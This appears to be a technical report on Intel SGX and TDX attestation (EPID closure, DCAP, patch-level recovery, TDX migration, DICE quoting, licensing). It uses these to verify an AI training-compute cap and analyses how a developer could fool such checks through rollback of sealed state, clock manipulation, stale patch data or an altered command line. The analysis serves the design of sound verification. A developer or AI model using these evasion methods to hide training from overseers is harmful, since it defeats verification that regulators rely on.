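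Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) signatures showed that a quote came from a genuine Intel chip without revealing which one. A verifier sent every quote to Intel's attestation service, which replied with the machine's patch status, so Intel had to apply one policy to everybody. After publishing a fix, Intel gave owners a set period to install it before the service began to report their machines as out of date. According to Intel, some software vendors wanted a longer grace period, some a shorter one and some none at all, so it chose a period that suited most of them.

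With DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives), the verifier or a company it trusts downloads collateral from Intel and checks quotes on its own computers. Intel never sees the individual quotes, and checks can continue through a short outage of its servers. But Intel still supplies all the collateral, including the data that identifies a genuine quoting enclave. DCAP therefore requires contact with Intel about once a month, rather than at every check as EPID did.

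Intel said it closed the EPID service because it no longer serviced many of the products that used it, newer products supported only DCAP, and it wanted to concentrate on the newer ones. It had restricted the service's test environment on 29 September 2024, six months before the closure. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* offered users two replacements: DCAP, and Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks quotes on a customer's behalf. Trust Authority brings back much of the old dependence on Intel, which again runs the check.

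### Who may start an enclave

A chip can use DCAP only if it has flexible launch control, a feature that addressed a different complaint about Intel's power over SGX. In the original design, the processor would not start an enclave without approval from a launch enclave, a small program that Intel had signed. The launch enclave approved finished software only if Intel had put its developer on a list, which required a licence from Intel.

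Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas of MIT criticised this arrangement in *Intel SGX Explained* (2016). They took Intel's patents as evidence that the launch enclave was meant to ensure that every enclave author had a business relationship with Intel. Because Intel had a near-monopoly on desktop and server processors at the time, they feared that it could decide which software companies succeeded. Under these rules, a regulator and a developer who had agreed on a program to add up training logs would also have needed Intel's permission to run it.

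Flexible launch control lets whoever controls the machine decide which enclaves may launch. The processor stores a hash of the public key used to verify the launch enclave's signature. On older chips this is permanently the hash of Intel's key, but with flexible launch control the firmware or operating system can replace it. The standard Linux kernel relies on this and will not enable SGX on a chip without it.

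This largely met the objection about launching enclaves but did little about attestation. The owner of a machine can now start an enclave without Intel's knowledge, but still needs a chain of certificates that ends at Intel to convince anyone elsewhere that the enclave is genuine.

### Which chips could still attest

Intel says that any processor with both SGX and flexible launch control supports DCAP. In 2022 it also said that every consumer chip with SGX could use EPID, but that it had dropped EPID from Xeon Scalable chips starting with the third generation, mainly because data-centre customers wanted to rely less on Intel's infrastructure.

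| Processors with SGX | EPID (until 2 April 2025) | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Core, 6th and 7th generations | Yes | No |
| Core, 8th to 10th generations | Yes | Only with flexible launch control |
| Xeon E, for small servers and workstations | Yes | Some models, with suitable firmware |
| Xeon Scalable, 3rd generation and later | No | Yes |

Some consumer chips therefore had an official method of remote attestation after the closure, and Intel continued to maintain the data behind it. The table of affected processors in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists a flaw in 10th-generation Core chips that was disclosed on 13 May 2025, six weeks after the EPID service closed. Intel classed the remedy as an update that SGX attestation can confirm.

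Few consumers could use the method in practice. Most PCs run Windows, and Intel's release notes for the Windows version of DCAP list only Xeon E and third-generation Xeon Scalable processors as suitable hardware (Intel, 2026). The owner of a Core chip would probably have needed Linux and a PC with flexible launch control. CyberLink therefore had no replacement that Intel officially supported on Windows PCs with Core chips, which makes it more likely that the EPID closure ended Ultra HD playback in PowerDVD.

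10th-generation PCs without flexible launch control were affected most. They lost their only means of remote attestation while they were still supported, and no update could restore it. Intel plans to provide general security updates for that generation's Comet Lake chips until 30 June 2027.

### How old patch levels stop counting

When researchers find a flaw in SGX, an attacker may be able to forge quotes on any machine that has not been fixed. Intel restores trust through a process called TCB recovery. It releases new microcode or firmware with a higher security version number, which the operator installs, and publishes new collateral that marks the old version as out of date. An operator cannot simply claim to have installed the update, because the certificate for the machine's key records the version number of each protected component.

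The verifier compares these numbers with Intel's list of patch levels for that type of processor, ordered from newest to oldest. The machine gets the status of the first level that it matches or exceeds in every component. If there were only three components, the newest level might be (5, 3, 13), with the status "up to date", and the next (4, 3, 11), with the status "out of date". A machine at (4, 3, 13) misses the newest level because 4 is less than 5, so it counts as out of date, although two of its components are current.

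A fully patched machine may still get a warning. Intel gives the example of hyper-threading, which lets one processor core work on two streams of instructions at once. Some flaws remain a risk while it is on, so Intel's data then marks the machine as needing a different configuration. Other flaws need a fix in the enclave's own code, and Intel's data cannot show whether the programmer applied it. The parties to an AI agreement could check that, since they would have the source code.

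Old patch levels also remain acceptable for a while. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* explains that verifiers can ask for either "early" or "standard" patch data, with standard as the default. Intel updates the early data when it discloses a flaw or soon after, and the standard data 12 months later. For example, the flaws that Intel disclosed on 12 August 2025 did not affect the standard data until 12 August 2026.

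The long delay created a weakness, which Beekman (2025) described in *Act now* on the website of Fortanix, a confidential computing software company. Intel signs both versions of the data, and both are valid at the same time. They used to differ by at most six weeks, but the gap grew to six months for one recovery in 2024 and to twelve months for the next. A server operator could therefore put off security updates for a year and give the verifier the older data, and the verifier could not tell from Intel's signature alone. Fortanix reported the problem in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of the numbers that identify recent versions of the data, so that verifiers can reject data that is too old.

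Fortanix had a product to promote, but it described a real problem that would be worse under an AI agreement. A cloud company usually delays updates to avoid work or downtime, but a developer that wants to hide a training run might delay them to keep a known flaw available. The agreement should therefore state the oldest patch data that the verifier will accept.

Always demanding the newest data also has a drawback. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* says that a mistake by Intel in May 2025 made the early data too strict about one flaw. The data required new firmware, when new microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. An honest operator who had done everything necessary could therefore have received a worse result than they should have.

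### When Intel stops looking for flaws

TCB recovery also determines what happens to a chip's attestation after Intel stops supporting the chip. Intel ended servicing for most 6th-generation desktop Core chips in September 2022 and for the 7th generation in March 2024. Servicing for most 8th-generation desktop chips ended on 30 June 2025, less than three months after the EPID closure, so those that had moved to DCAP gained little time. Intel reserves the right to change such dates.

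Intel can end servicing for a chip in two stages. When general servicing ends, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. When all servicing ends, Intel no longer releases fixes or examines the chip for new flaws. Intel adds a notice to the chip's patch data at the next TCB recovery after each of these dates. Intel says that once the second notice appears, the chip can no longer get any positive attestation result.

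A machine that works perfectly and has every patch Intel released for it will therefore fail attestation, even if nobody has found a flaw in it. This default is reasonable for a bank or a cloud customer, because a chip that nobody examines may well have undiscovered flaws. But it means that the end of support eventually ends attestation too, unless the verifier decides otherwise.

The notice appears first in the early data, so a verifier that uses the standard data may not receive it until a year later. The same rule would presumably apply to the last SGX servers, which Antipov reports will get updates until the early 2030s. They would begin to fail attestation at the first TCB recovery after their servicing ends. A strict verifier might stop accepting them within months, and a lenient one a year after that.

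### Other expiry dates

Attestation also depends on several dates unrelated to the chip's condition. The most frequent comes from the 30-day limit on collateral. According to Intel, a data centre can meet this limit without connecting its SGX servers to the internet, because another computer can fetch the collateral files and staff can carry them to the servers.

The certificates that authenticate the collateral last longer but also expire. In the Intel forum thread *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, Kimura, who worked for Datachain, pointed out that the certificate behind Intel's patch data was close to the end of its seven-year life. Datachain's attestation system enforced every expiry date strictly, so Kimura asked whether Intel would replace the certificate in time. An Intel moderator answered that the company had issued a new one that day. Intel may have already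 planned the replacement, but a customer who depended on it had to ask. Kimura then asked which date counts if a certificate expires before the data it authenticates, and the thread ends without an answer.

Changes to software can also interrupt the supply of collateral. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* told customers to move to version 4 of the interface to Intel's certification service before the older versions closed on 30 April 2026. A verifier that did not switch would have been unable to fetch new collateral, and its last copies would have expired by the end of May, even though nothing had changed on the SGX machine.

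In March 2026 Intel said that it expected to end updates for its Windows SGX and DCAP software by the end of the year, with a final release in the second half. The Linux versions continue. An operator can move a server to Linux, but the program inside the enclave may need changes. If those changes alter its measurement, the parties have to agree on the new value.

### If Intel's services stopped on day 0

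Suppose a verifier relies on one third-generation Xeon Scalable server to run the training-log program, and all of Intel's attestation services stop for good on day 0. Intel has announced no such plan, and it gave months of warning before it closed the EPID service. In this example, the server has every available patch, its operator has stored the machine's certificate, and the verifier downloaded a full set of collateral just before day 0.

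Under EPID, the verifier could not have checked any new quotes from day 0 on. The checks still work at first under DCAP, because the server signs its own quotes and the verifier already has what it needs to check them.

But some events would now end attestation. If the operator replaced a processor or reset SGX in the firmware settings, the server would create new keys, and nobody could certify them. The developer could not register a second server either. If a file were missing from the operator's local store of collateral, the store could not fetch it. It would return an error instead, as Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes.

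The collateral expires on day 30. If the verifier had last refreshed it 20 days before the services stopped, it would expire on day 10. Once the collateral expires, a verifier that strictly enforces the expiry dates must reject the server's quotes, although neither the server nor the program has changed.

The verifier could also keep accepting attestations after the collateral expires. Intel designed its checking software to report expired collateral separately from the other results and to let the verifier ignore the expiry. The old signatures are still mathematically valid, but the verifier will not learn from Intel about keys revoked or flaws found after day 0, so it would have to assume that nothing important has happened since.

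That bet could be reasonable for some months. According to Intel, this type of processor needed fixes for flaws disclosed in autumn 2024 and May 2025, but not for those disclosed in August 2025 or February 2026. The verifier could also follow published security research, which doesn't depend on Intel's services.

The list of certificates revoked by Intel's root authority can stay valid for longer than 30 days. The example in Intel's setup guide was valid for a year, so a fresh copy might last until about day 365. The certificate used to sign the patch data could last several years more. If the one Intel issued in 2025 also runs for seven years, it will expire in 2032. The verifier could ignore these expiry dates too, with the same loss of information.

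A serious new flaw could be discovered at any time. Only Intel can sign new microcode, so the server would stay vulnerable. If the flaw let the developer extract the server's attestation key, the developer could forge quotes that pass every check, and quotes from that server would no longer be evidence of anything. If the attack required physical access to the server, seals and inspections might still make the quotes credible, but the verifier would then depend on them for much of the assurance that SGX was supposed to provide.

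The parties would need to settle this before day 0. For instance, they could agree that the verifier will accept quotes from this one server, with the agreed measurement and the last available patch data, for six months after Intel's services stop, or until researchers publish an attack that could forge such quotes. Without such a rule, the parties could reasonably disagree on day 31, with the developer calling the expired collateral a formality and the verifier calling it a failed inspection.

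## What is lost when SGX is redesigned or replaced by TDX?

When Intel moved SGX to large servers, it kept the feature's name and supporting services but changed what the feature guarantees. The protected memory grew from a few hundred megabytes to as much as a terabyte, but the processor could no longer detect when someone with physical access had restored old contents to it. Enclaves also lost a trusted clock and trusted counters. After a move from SGX to TDX, anyone who wants to check a small program must also check a whole operating system.

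### A bigger enclave with weaker checks

Intel released SGX on client machines first and then extended it to single-processor servers, according to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025). Servers with several processors needed further changes. *Scaling Intel SGX*, a set of slides about that work, gives the aim as "the same software development experience", with applications that run on any SGX machine. There were three obstacles to this: each processor had its own secret keys, processors needed secure access to memory attached to other processors, and the existing method of protecting memory was too slow and took up too much space for large amounts of it.

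Memory chips sit outside the processor, where someone who opens the machine can reach them. Client processors therefore encrypted each small block of an enclave's memory and stored a check value and a version number with it. The version number changed whenever the processor wrote to the block. A tree of further check values, known as a Merkle tree, protected the version numbers, and the top of the tree stayed inside the processor. If someone altered a block, the processor rejected it because it no longer matched its check value. The processor also rejected an older copy put back with its older check value, because the version number was wrong.

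Such a tree becomes expensive as memory grows. Suppose that each block is 64 bytes and that each point in the tree covers eight points below it. Then

levels = log₈(memory size ÷ 64 bytes)

which gives 7 levels for 128 megabytes and 11 for 512 gigabytes. A single read from memory may require a check at every level. A designer could avoid the extra levels by keeping more of the tree inside the processor, but that part would have to be 4,096 times as large. Intel gives a similar explanation on a support page: the tree takes up space on the chip and "doesn't expand easily".

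*SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new TEE for servers, says these overheads limited client enclaves to between 128 and 256 megabytes. Intel's support page lists a limit of 256 megabytes for its earlier platforms. The third generation of Xeon Scalable raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor, or one terabyte for a machine with two.

Intel reached these sizes by replacing the tree with AES-XTS, an encryption method also common on disks. Its output depends on the data, the key and the location in memory, but not on when the processor wrote the data. An old block put back in its original location therefore decrypts correctly, and without a version number the processor can't detect that the block is out of date. The server design still prevents other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing an enclave's memory directly, but it no longer protects against people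 with physical access to the hardware.

Some servers can restore part of that protection. In a paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) describes an optional scheme that stores a 28-bit integrity value with each block. A random change to a block would match its integrity value about once in 268 million attempts. But the scheme doesn't stop replay, because an attacker can put back an old block together with its old integrity value, and the two still match. According to an earlier edition of Intel's paper, both SGX and TDX can run with or without this scheme.

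| | Client SGX | SGX on Xeon Scalable |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | 128 to 256 MB | Up to 512 GB per processor |
| Someone physically alters memory | The processor detects it | The processor detects it only with the integrity option |
| Someone physically restores old contents | The processor detects it | The processor does not detect it |
| Trusted clock and counters | On some machines, through the Management Engine | None |

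The same program file has the same SGX measurement on an old laptop and on a new server, so the measurement does not show which SGX design a machine has. To find out, a verifier has to check the certificate for the machine's key, which records whether the machine has standard SGX, scalable SGX or scalable SGX with integrity. An agreement that required only "an SGX quote with this measurement" would have allowed the weaker design without anyone noticing the change.

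The training-log program in the earlier example would have fitted easily into the smallest client enclave, so it gains almost nothing from a terabyte of protected memory. It also loses a protection that matters when the machine's owner is under suspicion. Cloud customers with large databases probably benefited from the change, since they needed the extra memory more than that protection.

*SecScale* says that Intel dropped SGX from client chips because the old protection had such high overhead. That could be part of the reason, but it is the paper's interpretation, and Intel's own explanation was about what PC users needed. The paper proposes a design that aims to combine large enclaves with protection against replay, which suggests that losing this protection was partly an engineering choice. However, this is a research design, and no chip on the market uses it.

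The redesign also gave Intel a larger role in setting up each machine. The processors in a server now agree on shared keys, so an enclave gets the same identity whichever processor it runs on. According to Intel's setup guide, the server encrypts these keys and sends them to Intel's registration service, which checks that the processors are genuine and issues the machine's certificate. In the simplest form of registration, Intel also stores the encrypted keys. Operators can instead store the keys and send them with each request for a certificate. A government that distrusts Intel would presumably insist on this option, though Intel's service would still have to decrypt the keys to issue the certificate.

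### The missing counter and clock

Intel's blockchain lottery got the time from the Management Engine, a controller that also provided early SGX software with monotonic counters, which can go up but never down. Intel later removed both services from its SGX software for Linux, even on client machines, and Xeon Scalable servers do not offer them. SGX itself continued, so developers who lost the clock and counters could still use enclaves.

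A verification program that had to remember anything between restarts would need a counter. An enclave's memory disappears when the machine loses power, so the program must save its data on a disk that the developer controls. Sealing the data stops the developer from reading or changing the file, but the developer can still keep an old copy and put it back later.

Suppose that the training-log program reads one day's log at a time and seals its running total in a file every evening. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second add about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so the total is 3.5 × 10²⁴ after 10 days and 6.9 × 10²⁴ after 20. On the evening of day 20, the developer restarts the program with the file from day 10. When the program reports on day 30, it has counted only 20 days, for a total of 6.9 × 10²⁴. The true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, so the run has exceeded the cap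 of 10²⁵, but the program's verdict is "under".

The program would increment a monotonic counter each evening and save the new number with its total. On day 20 the counter would be at 20 but the restored file would contain 10, so the program could refuse to continue. Numbering the daily logs would also expose the gap, if the developer could not relabel them.

The clock matters if the program itself measures the length of the run. If an enclave gets the time from the operating system, the developer can make that time whatever they want. If the developer made the system's clock run at half speed, a 40-day run would look like 20 days. The program would again report 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, when the true number was 1.4 × 10²⁵.

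The verifier can replace both services, at the price of staying in regular contact. In place of the counter, the program can send the verifier a hash of its saved data every evening, inside a quote. When the program restarts, it asks the verifier for the latest hash and rejects any file that does not match. The verifier's nonces can replace the clock. If the verifier sends nonces at times s₁ and s₂, and receives quotes containing them at r₁ and r₂, then the time between the two quotes satisfies

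s₂ − r₁ ≤ elapsed time ≤ r₂ − s₁

If every reply takes a minute, the verifier knows the length of a 40-day run to within a minute, which is far more accurate than the calculation needs.

For a program as slow and simple as this one, losing these services is therefore only an inconvenience. The loss matters more if the two sides do not want a permanent connection to the data centre, or if a program must keep working while the connection is down. The old services also had a drawback, because they depended on a controller outside the processor, which was another Intel component that both sides had to trust.

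TDX does not solve the problem of manipulated time or outdated data. Cheng and colleagues list the time and the source of random numbers among the inputs to a trust domain that an attacker may be able to manipulate. A trust domain that saves its data on the developer's disk also has to guard against that data being replaced with an older copy.

### What Intel does not promise to resist

When researchers demonstrated physical attacks in 2025, Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope. But Cheng and colleagues, working from Intel's public documents in 2023, had included people who probe the connections to memory among the attackers that TDX has to consider. They made an exception for physical attacks that restore old memory contents, against which they said there was no defence. The parties to an AI agreement would do better to write down which kinds of physical access they mean to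 prevent, and how, than to rely on a reading of the vendor's documents.

Intel has begun to offer another kind of evidence about physical risk. Its list of TDX documents includes a December 2025 paper on platform ownership endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a machine. These endorsements would help a cloud customer who trusts a particular cloud company and wants to confirm that the company holds the server. They would help much less under an AI agreement if the developer owned the server, since they would only confirm that the party being checked holds the machine. They could be useful if the parties gave the server to a neutral host.

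### From part of a program to a whole machine

Intel plans to keep TDX but not SGX after Diamond Rapids. Moving to TDX is a much bigger change in what the verifier has to trust than the redesign of SGX was.

With SGX, the operating system stays outside the protected area. With TDX, the host operating system, which runs the physical server, also stays outside, but a guest operating system runs inside the trust domain with the program. Anything that can take control of the guest can change the program's answers.

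The TDX module sits between the two and runs in a special processor mode alongside the software that manages ordinary virtual machines, according to Intel's guide to enabling TDX. Intel's white paper on TDX says a trust domain must trust the processor, the TDX module, the Intel-authenticated code that loads the module, and the quoting enclave. It doesn't have to trust the host system, the machine's main firmware, attached devices or the administrator.

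| | SGX | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | Part of one application | A whole virtual machine |
| Code inside that the parties must inspect | The program and its libraries | The program, its libraries, the guest system and the virtual firmware |
| Intel software to trust | Microcode and Intel's attestation enclaves | The same, plus the TDX module and its loaders |
| Measurement | One hash of the enclave's initial state | One hash of the initial contents and four running hashes |
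| Work to adapt an existing program | Often a lot | Usually little |

Intel advertised SGX in 2025 as having the smallest trust boundary of any confidential computing technology in the data centre, and said this made it popular with customers who cared most about security. SGX's advantage over TDX is greatest for small programs written specially for an enclave. A company that uses Gramine to run an ordinary Linux program in an enclave must also trust Gramine and all the libraries the program uses, because they are in the enclave too.

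### Moving the training-log program

The training-log program would be easy to move from an enclave to a trust domain, because a trust domain can run an ordinary Linux program that opens a log, adds up some numbers and prints "under" or "over". A TDX report also has a field for arbitrary data, which can hold the same hash of the nonce, the verdict and the log's fingerprint.

The verifier has much more to do. With SGX, both sides read the program and its libraries, compiled them and compared one value. Now the verifier has to make sure that nothing else in the trust domain can change the verdict. It must inspect:

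- The virtual firmware, which starts the virtual machine and measures the software that it loads next.
- The guest system's kernel and the settings used to build it. The source code of Linux runs to about 40 million lines. A minimal build leaves most of them out, but what remains is still far longer than a program that adds up a log.
- The kernel's command line, a short text that switches options on and off when the system starts.
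- The initial files, which include the program, its libraries and the script that starts it. The verifier should look for a login prompt, a remote-access service or anything else that would let the developer in later.
- The settings of the virtual machine. Debug mode must be off. The host also supplies tables that describe the virtual hardware, and Cheng and colleagues count these among the inputs that an attacker can manipulate.
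- The version of the TDX module. The loader records the module's measurement and security version in hardware registers, according to Intel's white paper, so the verifier can compare them with the values that it expects.

The running hashes show whether the trust domain loaded the agreed software. In a simplified version with only one of them, the value starts at zero, and the system adds the hash of the kernel (K), then of the command line (L), then of the initial files (F):

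r₁ = SHA384(0 ‖ K)

r₂ = SHA384(r₁ ‖ L)

r₃ = SHA384(r₂ ‖ F)

Suppose the programmer carelessly lets the program read the cap from the command line, and the developer changes it there from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The kernel and the program are unchanged, so K and F stay the same, but L, r₂ and r₃ change. A verifier that checks r₃ will detect this, but one that checks only the hash of the initial contents will not, because that hash normally covers the virtual firmware and nothing that loads after it. In the SGX version, the cap was part of the enclave, so a single measurement covered it.

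The running hashes also depend on the software inside the trust domain to measure each new item before running it. If the startup script fetched a second program from a disk and ran it without measuring it, the hashes would stay the same. The parties could avoid this by putting everything into the initial files and giving the virtual machine no disk or other way to load code. The log would still have to come in from outside through unprotected memory, as it would with SGX, so the program would need to check a signature on it.

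Security updates create recurring work because Linux developers release kernel fixes almost every week, and each new kernel changes the running hash. The parties could approve a new value every time or keep an old kernel and accept its known flaws. Many of those flaws would be in parts that a minimal system doesn't contain, but somebody would have to check each one. An enclave would need a new measurement only when the program or one of its libraries changed.

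Even a genuine kernel may not protect a trust domain from its host. Operating systems normally trust the hardware they run on, but the host simulates much of a trust domain's hardware and may do so maliciously. Intel's documentation therefore includes guidance on hardening the guest kernel. A cloud customer has good reason to follow it, because the customer builds the virtual machine and wants protection from the host. Under an AI agreement, the developer might both run the host and build the virtual machine, so the verifier could not assume that the builder wanted to protect the virtual machine from the host.

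### Why TDX suits most users better

The easier migration that Intel advertises for TDX matters most to companies with much larger programs than this one. Such a company usually trusts its own operating system already and wants to keep the cloud provider out, so it will accept a larger trusted area to avoid rewriting anything.

Intel's TDX Connect also extends TDX's protection to attached devices that support it, and in 2025 Intel said that Nvidia planned to support the underlying method on its Blackwell AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel intends to expand TDX for cloud computing, business software and AI agents, and that demand is growing for control over sensitive data on other companies' machines.

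Some of this would help AI verification too. Besides adding up a log, a verifier might want to test a model, which needs an AI chip and a lot of memory. An enclave is badly suited to controlling an AI chip, whereas a trust domain can run the usual drivers and AI software. TDX would be better for that work even if Intel kept SGX. The loss mainly affects small programs that two parties who distrust each other can read in full, and few of Intel's customers need those.

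### A new signature for TDX

Intel also has to rebuild part of TDX before it can remove SGX, because TDX's quoting enclave is an SGX enclave. A chip without SGX could still run trust domains but could not sign quotes the way current chips do.

The planned replacement uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard for building a chain of certificates. It starts with a secret in the hardware and gives each layer of software a new secret:

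next secret = F(current secret, hash of the next layer)

F is a one-way function, so a layer cannot work out the secret of the layer below it. Each layer has a key that depends on its secret, and the layer below certifies that key. Changing a layer changes its key and the keys of all the layers above it. A verifier who follows the certificates can therefore see which software was running.

Intel engineers have been preparing Linux for this since at least February 2026, when Kuppuswamy proposed a larger memory buffer for quotes because DICE quotes are bigger than the existing ones. DICE quotes also have a different format, so verifiers will need new software to read them. Intel published a draft specification of the new signing method the same month, and still lists it among documents for community review, which it describes as not final.

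On 22 May, Xu sent the Linux developers 15 patches, *Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting* (2026), and asked only for initial comments. The signing code was mainly an example of how to use a more general addition to the TDX module. On 18 June, Xu sent a second version with 17 patches, *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (2026), and asked the developers to review the signing code for inclusion in Linux. The TDX module would produce quotes itself, without a separate service on the host. The change would also move TDX away from Intel's own formats and put all the attestation evidence inside the quote.

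According to Xu, a server would no longer have to contact Intel for a certificate before its quotes were useful. That would remove one difficulty in the day 0 example, where an operator could not start using a second server after Intel's services stopped. Verification would still depend on Intel, because the chain would begin with a secret in an Intel chip. A verifier would also still need some source of information about new flaws and revoked keys.

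The second version of the patches passed automated tests by syzbot (2026), which builds and starts kernel code and feeds it unusual inputs to look for crashes. These tests show that the patches did not obviously break Linux, but not that the signing method is secure or that the developers accept its design. Sean Christopherson, a Google engineer who helps maintain the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, asked why that part had to be involved when the TDX module could give quotes directly to the guest. Edgecombe (2026), an Intel engineer, replied on 30 June that the reasons were partly historical, that the proposed route let guests keep their existing interface, and that the makers of the TDX module had problems to solve before a direct route could work.

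The discussion was still open a month later. Another Intel engineer had proposed flexible buffers because quantum-resistant certificates are roughly 10 to 15 times as large as current ones. On 29 July Edgecombe suggested pausing that proposal. He pointed out that one argument for the signing design had been that guests would not need to change their buffer size, and now their buffers were changing anyway. He wanted to settle this inconsistency first and perhaps reconsider the options for DICE quotes.

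These delays do not yet endanger TDX users. As Fang (2026) explained in June, TDX can fall back on the SGX method if DICE is unavailable. Diamond Rapids will still have SGX when it goes on sale, so both methods can coexist for at least one more generation. The fallback disappears with the first server chip that lacks SGX. By then, the DICE method must work on Linux, and verifiers must be able to read its quotes.

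Switching an agreement from SGX to TDX would bring no promise from Intel that TDX will last longer. Intel (2026) states in the November 2026 edition of its main specification for the TDX module: "Intel does not guarantee the availability of these interfaces in any future product." This sentence is part of a standard legal notice and is no sign that Intel plans to drop TDX, which it is still extending. But Intel's documentation already lists incompatibilities between TDX versions 1.0 and 1.5 that may require existing users to change the host or the software inside a trust domain.

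## How do price and product tiers restrict a feature?

A vendor can keep making a feature and still leave many customers without it. Intel has offered parts of SGX and TDX only on certain processor models or to certain buyers, charged customers to raise memory limits set below what their chips could support, and sold attestation checks by subscription. Cloud companies can also retire the machines that support a feature. Intel has since chosen to relax most of its own restrictions, but customers had to wait for that decision.

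### Limits by processor model

The amount of memory that SGX can protect depends on the chip model, with limits ranging from 8 to 512 gigabytes across the third and fourth generations of Xeon Scalable server chips, according to a Lenovo server guide. When the fourth generation launched, only 37% of models had the maximum, according to ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*. Intel had given the cheaper models lower limits, and ServeTheHome thought 128 gigabytes might be too little for a server that runs many virtual machines.

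These limits do not affect the small training-log program, but they could prevent a verifier from loading a whole AI model into an enclave. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters alone, which is too much for a single processor with a 128-gigabyte limit.

SGX also depends on the server's memory. According to Lenovo's guide, it works on these chips only with 8, 12 or 16 memory modules per processor, in prescribed slots. A developer with the right processor but only four modules would need to buy more.

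Intel restricted TDX more tightly at first. According to Fuhry's Intel slides, *Intel® TDX Deep Dive*, TDX first became available on selected fourth-generation Xeon chips through four large cloud providers, with previews from early 2023. It became generally available with the fifth generation, launched at the end of 2023. So for most of that year, a developer could have new Xeon servers in its own data centre but no way to run a trust domain on them, while a competitor could rent one from a cloud provider.

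A buyer still cannot always tell from a Xeon's generation whether it supports TDX. Canonical's *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) on Ubuntu* lists only some fourth-generation models as suitable, but has no such restriction for the fifth generation or Xeon 6. A support page that Intel last reviewed in February 2026 contradicts itself by saying that TDX began with the fourth generation and then listing several third-generation models that support it. An agreement that required "a fourth-generation Xeon or newer" would admit some servers that cannot run TDX.

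### Paying to unlock what the chip already has

With Intel On Demand, Intel sold some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips with certain capabilities switched off and charged customers to switch them on. Customers could buy a permanent licence, either when the chip was made or later, or pay for metered use through a hardware provider. According to OSNews' *Intel officially introduces pay-as-you-go chip licensing*, the scheme would let Intel make fewer models and let customers upgrade a server without replacing its hardware.

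Intel On Demand limited the size of SGX's protected memory but not access to SGX itself. A customer with a commercial SGX licence asked on Intel's forum whether they would now have to pay again for security updates. Intel staff replied that On Demand was unrelated to updates and let owners of certain chips raise their protected memory limit to 512 gigabytes. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists SGX among the features that Intel locked, which makes the restriction sound broader than it was.

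Intel did not publish a price. Supermicro's *Intel® Built-In Accelerators* says only that each licence key costs extra, and Lenovo gave the SGX upgrade a part number. When the forum customer asked for documents about the scheme, Intel staff said the customer would first have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Activation also made the owner depend on another company's website. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, the customer ordered the upgrade, received a code by email and read an identification number from the processor. They then entered both on Lenovo's website, along with the server's model and serial number, and downloaded a key for that processor. Every processor in a server had to have the same upgrade, according to Lenovo's *Intel® On Demand*, so a two-processor machine presumably needed two keys.

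Intel On Demand now appears to be over. Intel archived the public repository for the scheme's software in November 2025, which Tom's Hardware, in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, took as a sign that Intel was ending the scheme. HotHardware reported that Intel had also removed its web pages about On Demand, and that the Xeon 6 chips code-named Granite Rapids do not include it. Byrne, in *It’s On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, had predicted that the scheme would fail because of paperwork. He argued that small customers would not want the administrative work, and that large ones could spread the work over many servers but had no need for upgrades.

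Buyers of newer chips are better off without the paid upgrade scheme. Intel lists 512 gigabytes of protected memory for Xeon 6 models with 96 cores and for those with 144. But someone who bought a cheaper fourth-generation chip and planned to upgrade it later may be unable to. The chip can protect more memory, but unlocking that capacity requires a key that Intel and its partners may no longer sell.

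### Paying for the check

A developer with the right chip may still need someone to check its quotes. Intel Trust Authority, the online checking service that Intel suggested as a replacement for EPID, began as a paid product. CRN's *Intel Launches Service To Verify Proper Handling Of Sensitive Data* described the September 2023 launch as part of an effort by Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, to earn more from software and services. Customers had to subscribe through an Intel sales representative. Intel also offered a 30-day trial but reserved the right to end it "for any reason, or no reason at all".

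In June 2025 Intel made the service free for customers who use TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud, according to Intel's *What's New* (2025). Intel did not offer support to anyone else. It still describes the service as free on selected clouds, with optional paid support. Intel also advertises checks for servers on a customer's own premises in its technical documentation, so a developer with its own data centre would need to ask which terms apply.

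Under the June 2025 service agreement, Intel can revoke customers' free access to Trust Authority, and customers cannot transfer it (Intel, 2025). Intel also does not offer the service to customers who live in China. Under these terms, an agreement between the United States and China could not rely on Trust Authority, even if the Chinese side were willing to pay for it.

The parties could instead use DCAP and run the checks themselves. That avoids a fee for Trust Authority, but they would still need Intel's collateral, which Intel licenses only for use in the customer's "internal attestation service". A regulator that checks a developer's server on its own computers might meet that condition, but a body that checks quotes on behalf of several governments might not. The parties would be wise to get Intel's written answer on this before they sign anything.

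Intel's own checking service, Trust Authority, uses SGX enclaves to run the programs that issue its results, according to Intel's documentation. Intel will therefore eventually have to move the service to something else.

### When a cloud company retires the machine

Customers who rent servers depend on the cloud company's plans as well as Intel's. Microsoft's DCsv2 machines offered SGX on a small Xeon E processor, and Microsoft set their retirement for 30 June 2026. According to *Retirement* (2025), a blog's summary of Microsoft's notice, Microsoft stopped accepting new subscriptions for these machines on 1 July 2025 because of limited capacity. This pattern is common on Azure, and DeMichillie (2025) warns in *How to Plan for Azure VM Retirement* that a type of machine can become hard to get well before its official end.

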